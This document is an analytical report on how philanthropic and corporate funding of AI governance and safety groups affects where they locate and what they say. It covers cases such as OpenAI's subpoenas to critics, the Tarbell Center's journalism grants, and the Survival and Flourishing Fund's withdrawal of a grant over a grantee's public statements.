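Eligibility rules can determine in advance how many grant recipients a country has. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* requires applicants to be in the United States, projects to focus on American communities, and the lead organisation to be a 501(c)(3) charity. Individuals need a fiscal sponsor or another 501(c)(3) charity. So all the winners will be American, even if there are better proposals in Canada. AI Forge accepts only American universities and military academies, and Mercor's safety fund accepts only institutions in the United States and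 Britain.

These rules restrict which organisations can get money, so they may well affect where people set up new ones. But a list of winners from such a call isn't evidence that funders prefer American groups when they have a free choice. SFF's round is a better test of that, since groups in at least 11 countries received recommendations. Britain's Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries, but it has described only a few of its 60 winners in detail.

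### Do funders prefer local recipients?

The best evidence that funders favour nearby organisations comes from American science philanthropy. In *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022) used the tax forms that American non-profits filed for 2010 to 2019 to identify 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, to universities and other bodies involved in research.

About 35% of the grants, and 49% of the money, stayed in the funder's own state. Shekhtman and colleagues calculated that only about 5% of grants would have stayed in the state if funders had ignored geography and each state had kept its actual number of recipients.

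Large foundations with many recipients gave less locally. Funders with a single recipient chose one in their own state more than 60% of the time, compared with about 10% for funders with over 1,000 recipients. But 27 large foundations with an explicit mission to advance science gave 30% of their money within their own state on average. The Gates Foundation gave institutions in Washington State ten times as much as the random model predicted, and the Templeton Foundation gave institutions in Pennsylvania 1.6 times the predicted amount.

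The random model accounts poorly for merit because it assumes that every recipient is equally deserving. Rich foundations and strong universities are often in the same states, and a foundation may have spent decades building up the local university that now wins its grants. The excess is therefore a good measure of local concentration but not of favouritism.

Funders also tended to keep supporting the same recipients. In 69% of cases, a funder that gave a grant one year gave the same recipient another the next year, compared with 8% in a random network. Among funding relationships that had already lasted seven years, nearly 90% continued for another. The typical grant size barely changed over that time, so a recipient's first grant largely determined the size of later ones.

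Shekhtman and colleagues describe these relationships as becoming entrenched, but some of the rise from 69% to 90% could come from weaker relationships ending sooner. If half of all pairs had a 90% chance of renewal every year and the other half had 48%, the average would be 69% in the first year. After seven years almost all the weaker pairs would have ended, so the average among the survivors would be about 90%, even though no pair's chance of renewal had changed.

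The finding about renewals probably applies to AI governance better than the finding about distance. The European AI & Society Fund renewed 14 of the 24 grantees it assessed in one round, or 58%, not far below the rate in American science. Funders of AI governance also share recipients. For example, MacArthur and Humanity AI's pool both funded AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center. In the science data, two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times as likely as a random pair to share another. An organisation that found a funder early may therefore attract others, which would help an early cluster to survive.

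The evidence on distance is harder to apply. Most of the money in the study went to universities, which have local alumni and hospitals that nearby donors use, while an AI think tank has neither. American states also share a language and a federal tax code, so giving across a state border is much easier than giving across a national one. Most importantly, the study left out grants to foreign organisations, so it can't show whether American foundations prefer American groups to foreign ones.

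### Four explanations and three funding shocks

There are four possible explanations for why organisations cluster in a country with a lot of money, and the effect of a large funder suddenly withdrawing would depend on which one is correct.

| Explanation | What should happen after a large funder withdraws |
|---|---|
| Funders choose groups near them | Groups close to that funder shrink most |
| Founders move towards funders | New groups start near the remaining funders, and some old ones move there |
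| Groups and funders both follow AI companies and governments | Groups may shrink, but the clusters stay where they are |
| Funders can see only groups that work in English | Groups that work in English replace the money soonest, wherever they are |

Three past shocks help to test these predictions, though each coincided with other large changes.

FTX was a major source of AI safety grants until it collapsed in November 2022. It had its headquarters in the Bahamas and paid for some people in effective altruism to live and work there, so founders briefly moved closer to a funder. But no lasting cluster of AI organisations formed in Nassau.

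The number of groups elsewhere kept growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 49 organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, with the equivalent of 500 full-time staff. Growth seems to have sped up around 2023, just after FTX collapsed, although a straight line also fits the data since 2010 well. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse, and governments began creating AI safety institutes a year later. This timing fits the explanation that groups follow AI companies and governments, but the evidence is weak because the totals aren't broken down by country and may leave out groups that closed before 2025.

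Open Society's retreat from the EU in 2023 fits the same explanation. It planned deep staff cuts in Berlin and Brussels, two cities with many digital rights groups. European Digital Rights stayed in Brussels, and AlgorithmWatch and interface stayed in Berlin. A group trying to influence the AI Act has little reason to move to New York just because a foundation there has more money. But Open Society continued some of its funding in Europe and other foundations remained, so the groups never had to choose between moving and closing.

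The American aid cuts of 2025 fit less well with the idea that funders simply prefer nearby groups. The US government had paid for work as far away as Kampala and Dhaka, and groups there shrank when the money stopped. But most of USAID's money went first to large international contractors, many of them American, so officials may have preferred familiar organisations even when the work was far away.

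The aid cuts also suggest that publishing in English is not enough to attract new donors. CIPESA in Uganda and many Kenyan and Nigerian groups publish in English, but they received only a little new money. Freedom House, based in Washington, quickly found Dutch and corporate donors for its internet survey. Its advantage was probably its reputation and contacts, since the African groups also publish in English.

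English may still be close to a requirement for some funders. Kenya and Singapore are the only countries on SFF's 2025 list outside Europe, North America and Israel, and English is an official language in both. Groups that publish in Spanish or Polish also have trouble becoming known abroad. The research group in Prague that received one of SFF's larger recommendations, $706,000, works in English, so a group's working language seems to matter more than its country's.

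There is little direct evidence that founders move permanently to be near funders. The directories record where an organisation is now, but not where its founders lived before they started it, so they can't be used to distinguish a founder who moved to Berkeley for a grant from one who already worked there.

The location of AI companies and governments seems to best explain where policy groups settle, and funders' contacts seem to decide which of those groups get funded. But we can't use the American cluster to separate the possible explanations, because the United States has the largest AI companies, the richest donors and an English-speaking public. Private investment in AI there reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Some of that investment raises the value of shares that donors hold, so even the explanations based on companies and on donors'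 money overlap.

### Groups in places with little money, and money without groups

Brussels is a better test because it has lawmakers but few large AI donors or companies. Only one of the nine European foundations that support the European AI & Society Fund is Belgian. But European Digital Rights and BEUC work in Brussels, close to the Commission and the Parliament, and the American Center for Democracy and Technology has an office there. Geneva attracts groups for a similar reason. The Simon Institute, which received $400,000 in SFF's 2025 round, works there on international governance, near the United Nations' European headquarters.

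Some groups have also grown without a rich funder nearby. In Vienna, noyb relies mainly on individual members and donors, and the Internet Freedom Foundation has raised small gifts across India. Their money came from people who already cared about privacy or digital rights, and neither group had to attract a large AI funder first.

The Gulf states, by contrast, have plenty of money for AI, but repression keeps independent human rights groups from working openly there. McCarthy and Zald recognised this limit.

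*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes China's network of AI safety institutions as having no staff of its own and almost no budget, yet the network represents Chinese experts abroad and advises the government. Its member institutions, including Tsinghua University, already employ the researchers. The network would therefore appear on a map of organisations but probably not on a map of grants.

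## Does the source of money change what organisations say and do?

Donors clearly affect which views on AI governance have enough staff and money behind them to reach governments. It is harder to establish whether they also change the views of the organisations they fund. Studies of other subjects suggest they sometimes do, and in 2026 a large funder of AI safety withdrew a grant because of what the recipient had said in public.

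### Resource dependence theory

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that every organisation needs resources that outsiders control, which gives those outsiders power over it. A donor's power depends on how badly the organisation needs the money, how freely the donor can withhold it, and how easily the organisation could replace it.

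By this measure, a member who pays noyb €100 a year has almost no power over it, while Coefficient Giving has a great deal of power over the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that funds reporting on AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in the Trace database, lists about $26.0 million received since 2022, including $23.1 million (89%) from Coefficient and $2.1 million from Jaan Tallinn, the next largest donor.

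A funder may have power over a grantee and not use it. Pfeffer and Salancik also expected managers to protect themselves, for example by finding more donors. Funders can depend on grantees too. Coefficient wants to give away $1 billion in a year and has had trouble finding enough good projects, so a well-run grantee can disagree with it at less risk than the 89% suggests.

### Selection, adjustment and conditions

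A grantee's statements may match its funder's opinions for three reasons. The funder may have selected a group that already agreed with it. The group may have adjusted what it says to win or keep a grant. Or the funder may have imposed a condition, such as a right to approve reports before publication.

Donors can change a debate just by choosing which organisations to fund, even if no organisation changes its views. Suppose a country has 100 think tanks that each publish three reports a year on AI, and 30 of them favour licensing AI developers. A donor who also favours licensing funds 20 of those 30, and each of the 20 then publishes nine reports a year. If the other 80 think tanks still publish three each, the share of reports that come from think tanks favouring licensing rises from 30% to 50%.

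| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the 20 funded think tanks | 60 | 180 |
| Reports from the other 10 that favour licensing | 30 | 30 |
| Reports from the 70 that don't | 210 | 210 |
| Share of all reports that favour licensing | 30% | 50% |

Nobody has changed their mind, and every researcher could truthfully deny having been bought. But a minister's adviser who reads the reports would now think that experts are evenly split.

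Dates can help to identify selection, where a funder chooses a group that already agrees with it, because the group's position should then be older than the grant. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) describes a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness with the message that nobody should build powerful AI before people know how to make it safe. PauseAI has called for a halt since 2023, so the institute had no need to dictate that message, even though it looks like a condition of the grant.

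If organisations adjust to suit a funder, their behaviour should change after the grant, and perhaps change back when the money ends. The best test would compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed out. Britain's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so the weakest winners and the strongest losers were probably similar beforehand. If their publications later diverged, the money would be a likely cause. Even this test would miss much of what matters, because organisations probably adjust most often by leaving something unsaid.

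Conditions are the easiest of the three to prove if somebody publishes the grant agreement, which rarely happens.

A single grant can involve more than one of these effects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes Tallinn's priorities as guidance for its 2026 round. The guidance helps the fund select projects he likes, but applicants also learn from it how to describe their work.

### What studies of donors have found

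The most careful study of company gifts to non-profits, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand et al., 2021), matched grants from corporate foundations with the comments that companies and non-profits sent to American federal agencies on proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's than those of other non-profits were. When a company's grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's own comment.

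The timing makes it hard to explain these results by long-standing agreement alone. But a company might donate because it knows a friendly group is about to comment, or the grant might pay for a comment the group already wanted to write. The study therefore shows that company money affects which arguments agencies hear, but not that anyone changed their opinion.

Interviews can reveal pressure that isn't visible in published work. For *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed grant managers and current and former think tank analysts about the funding of research on nuclear weapons policy. They found examples of funders filtering out unwelcome perspectives, analysts censoring themselves, and work being directly censored. Such interviews can't show how common these practices are, and people who left after a quarrel may be more willing to talk.

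Medicine has better data on the effects of funding. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Some of this difference arises because companies can choose to test products that look promising. The figure for conclusions is more relevant to think tanks, because their reports consist mostly of interpretation.

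Research on technology companies' funding of academics has mainly measured how many receive it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Among the professors whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This shows how many academics might feel pressure, but not whether the money affected what they wrote.

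Neutral investigators of funding ties are hard to find. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog, listed 329 papers, on policy questions of interest to Google, whose authors had some financial link to the company. It said two-thirds didn't disclose the link. Google called the report misleading, because many of the links were gifts to an author's institution. The watchdog's project on Google had taken money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court.

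Company money may have most influence by making some questions easier to ask than others. Green (2021) argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that the ethics work companies embrace focuses on how to design technology better and seldom on whether to build it. He calls the result "ethics-washing", because companies can use the language of ethics to deflect criticism and regulation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, makes a similar complaint about the Laude Institute, launched by a co-founder of the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity. The institute uses technology money and $17.25 million from the National Science Foundation to give eight research teams $250,000 each and let them compete for $10 million. Its permitted topics include retraining workers, but a researcher who wanted to study whether employers should be free to replace those workers would find it harder to apply.

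None of these studies covered AI governance groups that depend on foundations. Oil companies and drug makers have a direct commercial interest in what their grantees publish, while most foundations don't. The studies make it likely that foundations have some influence on the groups they fund, but they don't show how much.

### The charge that one network pays for the alarm

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies, through a programme run by the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected that people paid by a donor worried about catastrophe were helping to write the rules. Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that Horizon ran the programme independently. Two months later *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped to pay for AI fellows in Congress,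 through a scientific association.

A fellowship programme can have influence through the people it selects, even when nobody gives them instructions. A congressional office short of expertise gets a capable assistant for free, and the candidates come from the circles where the programme recruits, though the office still chooses whether to take them.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the broader charge that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that it was frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company agreed with the administration on many questions. He also pointed out that SB 53, the Californian safety law it had supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year.

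Critics have since made the same charge against groups that Anthropic doesn't fund. Crozier (2026) argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies fund organisations that warn about AI. Wang (2026) investigated the subject for a student newspaper in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, and alleged a premeditated effort by charities, campaign groups and political committees to win public support for slowing AI development.

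Critics are right that Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pay for a large part of the field, and that Moskovitz and Tallinn, who finance them, both invested early in Anthropic. Stan describes how this became awkward when Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, investigated OpenAI's agents. The investigation depended on a funder whose main donor had backed OpenAI's closest rival.

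The claim that this money serves Anthropic is much weaker. The Future of Life Institute was funding work on the dangers of advanced AI in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. In 2025, Tallinn's fund also backed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt that would destroy most of the value of Anthropic's shares. An investor trying to protect those shares would be unlikely to fund the institute. A more plausible bias is that grantees criticise Anthropic less readily than OpenAI. Researchers could test this by comparing how often grantees criticise each company for similar conduct.

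Sacks also argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. The rise coincided with the release of ChatGPT. Between 2024 and 2025 Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled, yet concern hardly changed. (The centre's parent, the Pew Charitable Trusts, gives to METR, but the trend began too early for that gift to explain it.) The money may still have influenced legislators more than the public, or may take longer to have an effect.

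### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to find out who was funding some of its critics. Elon Musk had sued the company over its change from a non-profit to a profit-seeking structure, and OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits. They included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the watchdog The Midas Project, and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53.

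Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home one evening. It asked about Encode's communications on SB 53 as well as about Musk. Calvin considered it an attempt to intimidate critics while the state legislature was still debating the bill. Encode and The Midas Project both said they had taken no money from Musk.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so OpenAI had good reason to ask whether Musk was behind it. He called such requests normal in litigation. But Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem "great".

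OpenAI had a reasonable argument for asking about Musk, an early donor to the Future of Life Institute who was now OpenAI's opponent in court. It is much less clear why his lawsuit required a group's correspondence about a state law. Whatever OpenAI intended, an organisation with a handful of staff has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, using money meant for its work.

Forcing groups to name their donors can also discourage people from giving. The US Supreme Court recognised a related danger in 1958, when it ruled that Alabama couldn't make the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, hand over its membership list. The OpenAI case shows that a company can put pressure on a group's independence without ever having funded it.

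### Ten million dollars for AI journalism

Journalists decide which organisations the public hears from, so funding them can be more influential than funding another think tank. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center promised at least $10 million for coverage of AI by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. The first two grants went to projects at the American public broadcaster NPR: $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence.

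Tarbell's new fund works out at roughly $8 million a year, at least 20 times as much as it gave before. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) put those earlier grants at about $400,000 over four years, while Tarbell's appeal on Manifund listed $400,000 for a single year. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, and *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reported that they can pay for whole new reporting teams. A newsroom could come to depend on a grant of that size, unlike a freelance reporter who gets $5,000 for one article.

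Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said that it keeps donors away from its decisions and stays away from the newsrooms it funds. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell chooses its fellows for their skill and knowledge, not "ideological alignment". NBC disclosed to readers of a fellow's work that the Future of Life Institute partly funds Tarbell. Roose said that Tarbell hadn't interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter.

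There is no evidence that Tarbell has edited or blocked a story, but it influences coverage through its choice of subjects. In its appeal, Tarbell said it wanted newsrooms to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change and to have reporters who understand its "societal-scale risks". The new fund's priorities include how AI companies and allied political groups influence American politics. That is a good subject, but donors who fear AI also fund groups that influence American politics, and Tarbell gets most of its money from one of those donors. NPR's new reporters on power and influence should cover the groups on both sides.

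A November 2026 case at *The New York Times* involved weaker financial links but worse disclosure. On the day Anthropic set the price of its shares, the paper published an essay by its new columnist Jasmine Sun on what Anthropic's employees believe. Earlier that year she had received $50,000 through a residency for reporters at the Omidyar Network, which owned Anthropic shares. 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the website ZeroHedge, noted that the essay didn't mention this.

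The Omidyar Network said that its resident reporters have full editorial freedom. Tarbell, which had also given Sun money, said its grant was for an article about data centres that did disclose the link. The Chinese account acknowledged that nobody had direct evidence that an investor had interfered. A one-sentence disclosure under the essay would have answered most of the criticism.

The same account reported a much more direct use of a funded outlet. *Transformer*, a newsletter that Tarbell publishes, called on 9 November for Jensen Huang to resign as head of Nvidia. Huang resigned three days later, and the board reappointed him on 23 November. The timing doesn't prove that the article had any effect. *Transformer*'s ethics page lists Coefficient as its main funder, so readers could at least find out who funded it.

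AI companies fund journalism too. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reported that OpenAI was the only funder of a new $10 million round of fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Half of the money is credit for OpenAI's products. The fellowships help newsrooms use AI, so the most likely effect is that more newsrooms will rely on the products of a company they should be investigating.

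### Company-funded groups and rights foundations

The best-known dispute over a company's influence on a technology think tank was at New America, in Washington, in 2017. New America had received more than $21 million from Google and its then chairman, Eric Schmidt, since 1999. Barry Lynn, who led a team there studying monopolies, published a statement praising the EU for fining Google. Within months New America had parted with him and his team. Lynn blamed pressure from Google. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who ran New America, denied this and said Lynn had refused to work openly with his colleagues. But she had asked him, in an earlier email about one of his events, to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others". Google said it had no part in the decision.

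Even if Slaughter's account is right, the email still shows the kind of adjustment the theory predicts, because she was worrying about a donor's reaction before the donor had asked for anything.

The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 from the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. According to Green, Access Now said that civil society had a shrinking role there and that it had seen no change in the companies' attitudes. The charge is that the companies gained respectability from the campaigners' names without changing their conduct.

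Foundations that support rights groups have their own aims. The Ford Foundation wrote that Humanity AI's grants would pay for research and storytelling to "make the case for an AI industry that works for people". The Pulitzer Center, one of the grantees, announced support of up to $25,000 each for nine journalists in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026). The article accused technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction. A reporter who took warnings of extinction seriously might well hesitate to apply. Tarbell and the Pulitzer Center both promise reporters independence, but each has taken a public position on which dangers deserve attention.

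Historians have found stronger effects in older movements. Megan Ming Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), argued that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, helped shift the NAACP's priorities from mob violence against Black Americans to education in the 1920s and 1930s. The NAACP badly needed the money, and the foundation preferred education. The resulting campaign eventually led to the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so a grantee's change of course can do great good even when it is partly a donor's choice, as it was here.

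The Omidyar Network also makes it harder to separate company money from independent foundations. It helps to lead Humanity AI, which says it wants to reduce the influence of AI developers. In March 2024 the network bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX, and they were worth more than $55 million when trading opened in November 2026. The network says it bought them to hold Anthropic to its social mission. Even so, if a group with an Omidyar grant campaigns for strict limits on AI companies, its success could cost its funder tens of millions of dollars.

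### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its grantees' speech

The 2026 disputes at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) involved an explicit condition about speech. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the grant process, said it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI.

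Applying these rules went badly. On 9 September the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged delays and "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators", and said some applications the evaluators had recommended never went forward. According to Manifund, the company asked its panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, equal to more than a quarter of the number the round finally recommended, so the disagreement went far beyond one or two people. Early messages also implied that the panel could veto grants, which the company later said was wrong.

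On 3 October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, calling some of his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

There is a good case for some rule. Tallinn and Moskovitz have no duty to fund anyone, and a single grantee who encouraged violence could put people in danger and discredit every group they fund. A ban on advocating violence is clear enough to follow, but the phrase "inflame and coarsen" is not. A protest outside an AI company's office is meant to make people angry, and campaigners could reasonably disagree about whether calling its executives reckless is coarse or accurate.

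Grantees who can't tell where the limit is will probably stay well inside it. This affects campaigners far more than researchers who work on the mathematics of AI safety. Comparing one public withdrawal with the 115 grants that went ahead may understate the effect, because there is no list of posts that people decided not to publish. SFF could reduce the problem by publishing anonymised examples of statements within and beyond the limit.

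American public bodies have less freedom than private donors to withdraw money over a grantee's opinions. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports that the court declined on 16 November to hear a case about federal grants to University of California researchers. Agencies had ended the grants because they related to diversity and inclusion. The court's decision leaves in place a lower court's ruling that this probably violated the First Amendment. The First Amendment restricts only governments, so it doesn't protect a grantee of SFF who loses money over an opinion.

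### What independence rules can and can't do

**Disclosure** lets readers take a donor's interest into account, and makes a secret arrangement like OpenAI's with Epoch AI harder to maintain. The rules vary. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000, while Poynter, an American journalism institute, names those who give $50,000 or more. A donor list on a website is also of little use to someone reading an article elsewhere, as the *New York Times* case showed.

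People also don't know how much to discount what they read. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, their suggestions were roughly a fifth higher than when they didn't have to, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate.

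**Caps on any one donor's share of income** let a grantee survive losing that donor, which gives it the confidence to disagree. But they can greatly reduce income in a field with few donors. If Tarbell had limited every donor to 30% of its income, and the others had given what they did, it could have accepted only about $1.2 million from Coefficient instead of $23.1 million. Its total income would have been $4.1 million instead of $26.0 million, and Tallinn's share would then have exceeded the cap as well. A cap applied to each fund separately also fails to limit dependence on a person who gives through more than one, as Moskovitz does through Coefficient and SFF.

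Refusing company money removes the donors with the most obvious reason to want softer criticism. As worded, Astralis's ban on money from the major AI companies and their employees would still allow donations from a large investor in Anthropic who had never worked there, even though that person might have more to lose from regulation than a junior engineer at an AI company. Astralis's grantees also still depend on Astralis for funding.

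Giving away equity deals with part of the investor problem. Under the policy Coefficient announced in October 2026, its shares in AI companies normally go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so its staff can recommend a grant for tougher regulation without reducing the money Coefficient has to give. According to Manifund, the foundation reports that Coefficient plans to make several hundred million dollars' worth of such investments by the end of 2027.

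Coefficient still has some interest, because it supports the malaria charity and would presumably like the charity's shares to do well. The policy also doesn't cover donors' own holdings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz still have much of their wealth tied to AI. They could settle this by publishing their holdings in AI companies.

Core funding takes away a funder's power to direct particular pieces of work, so a director can drop a report the funder wanted and start one it would dislike. But the grant still has to be renewed, so a director with a three-year grant may speak less freely in the third year than in the first. Funders could weaken this effect by deciding on renewal a year early, or by guaranteeing a final year's money to any group they drop.

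**Editorial independence clauses** stop a donor from approving, changing or blocking a text. The news agency AP calls its control over its journalism "non-negotiable" and reviews each foundation's commitment to editorial independence before taking its money. In November 2026 Poynter published guidelines for funders, which Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* describes as a free toolkit for anticipating conflicts of interest. A think tank could use the same kind of clause in its grant agreements. The clause would protect a report that was already planned, but the funder would still choose which subjects to pay for and whom to fund next time.
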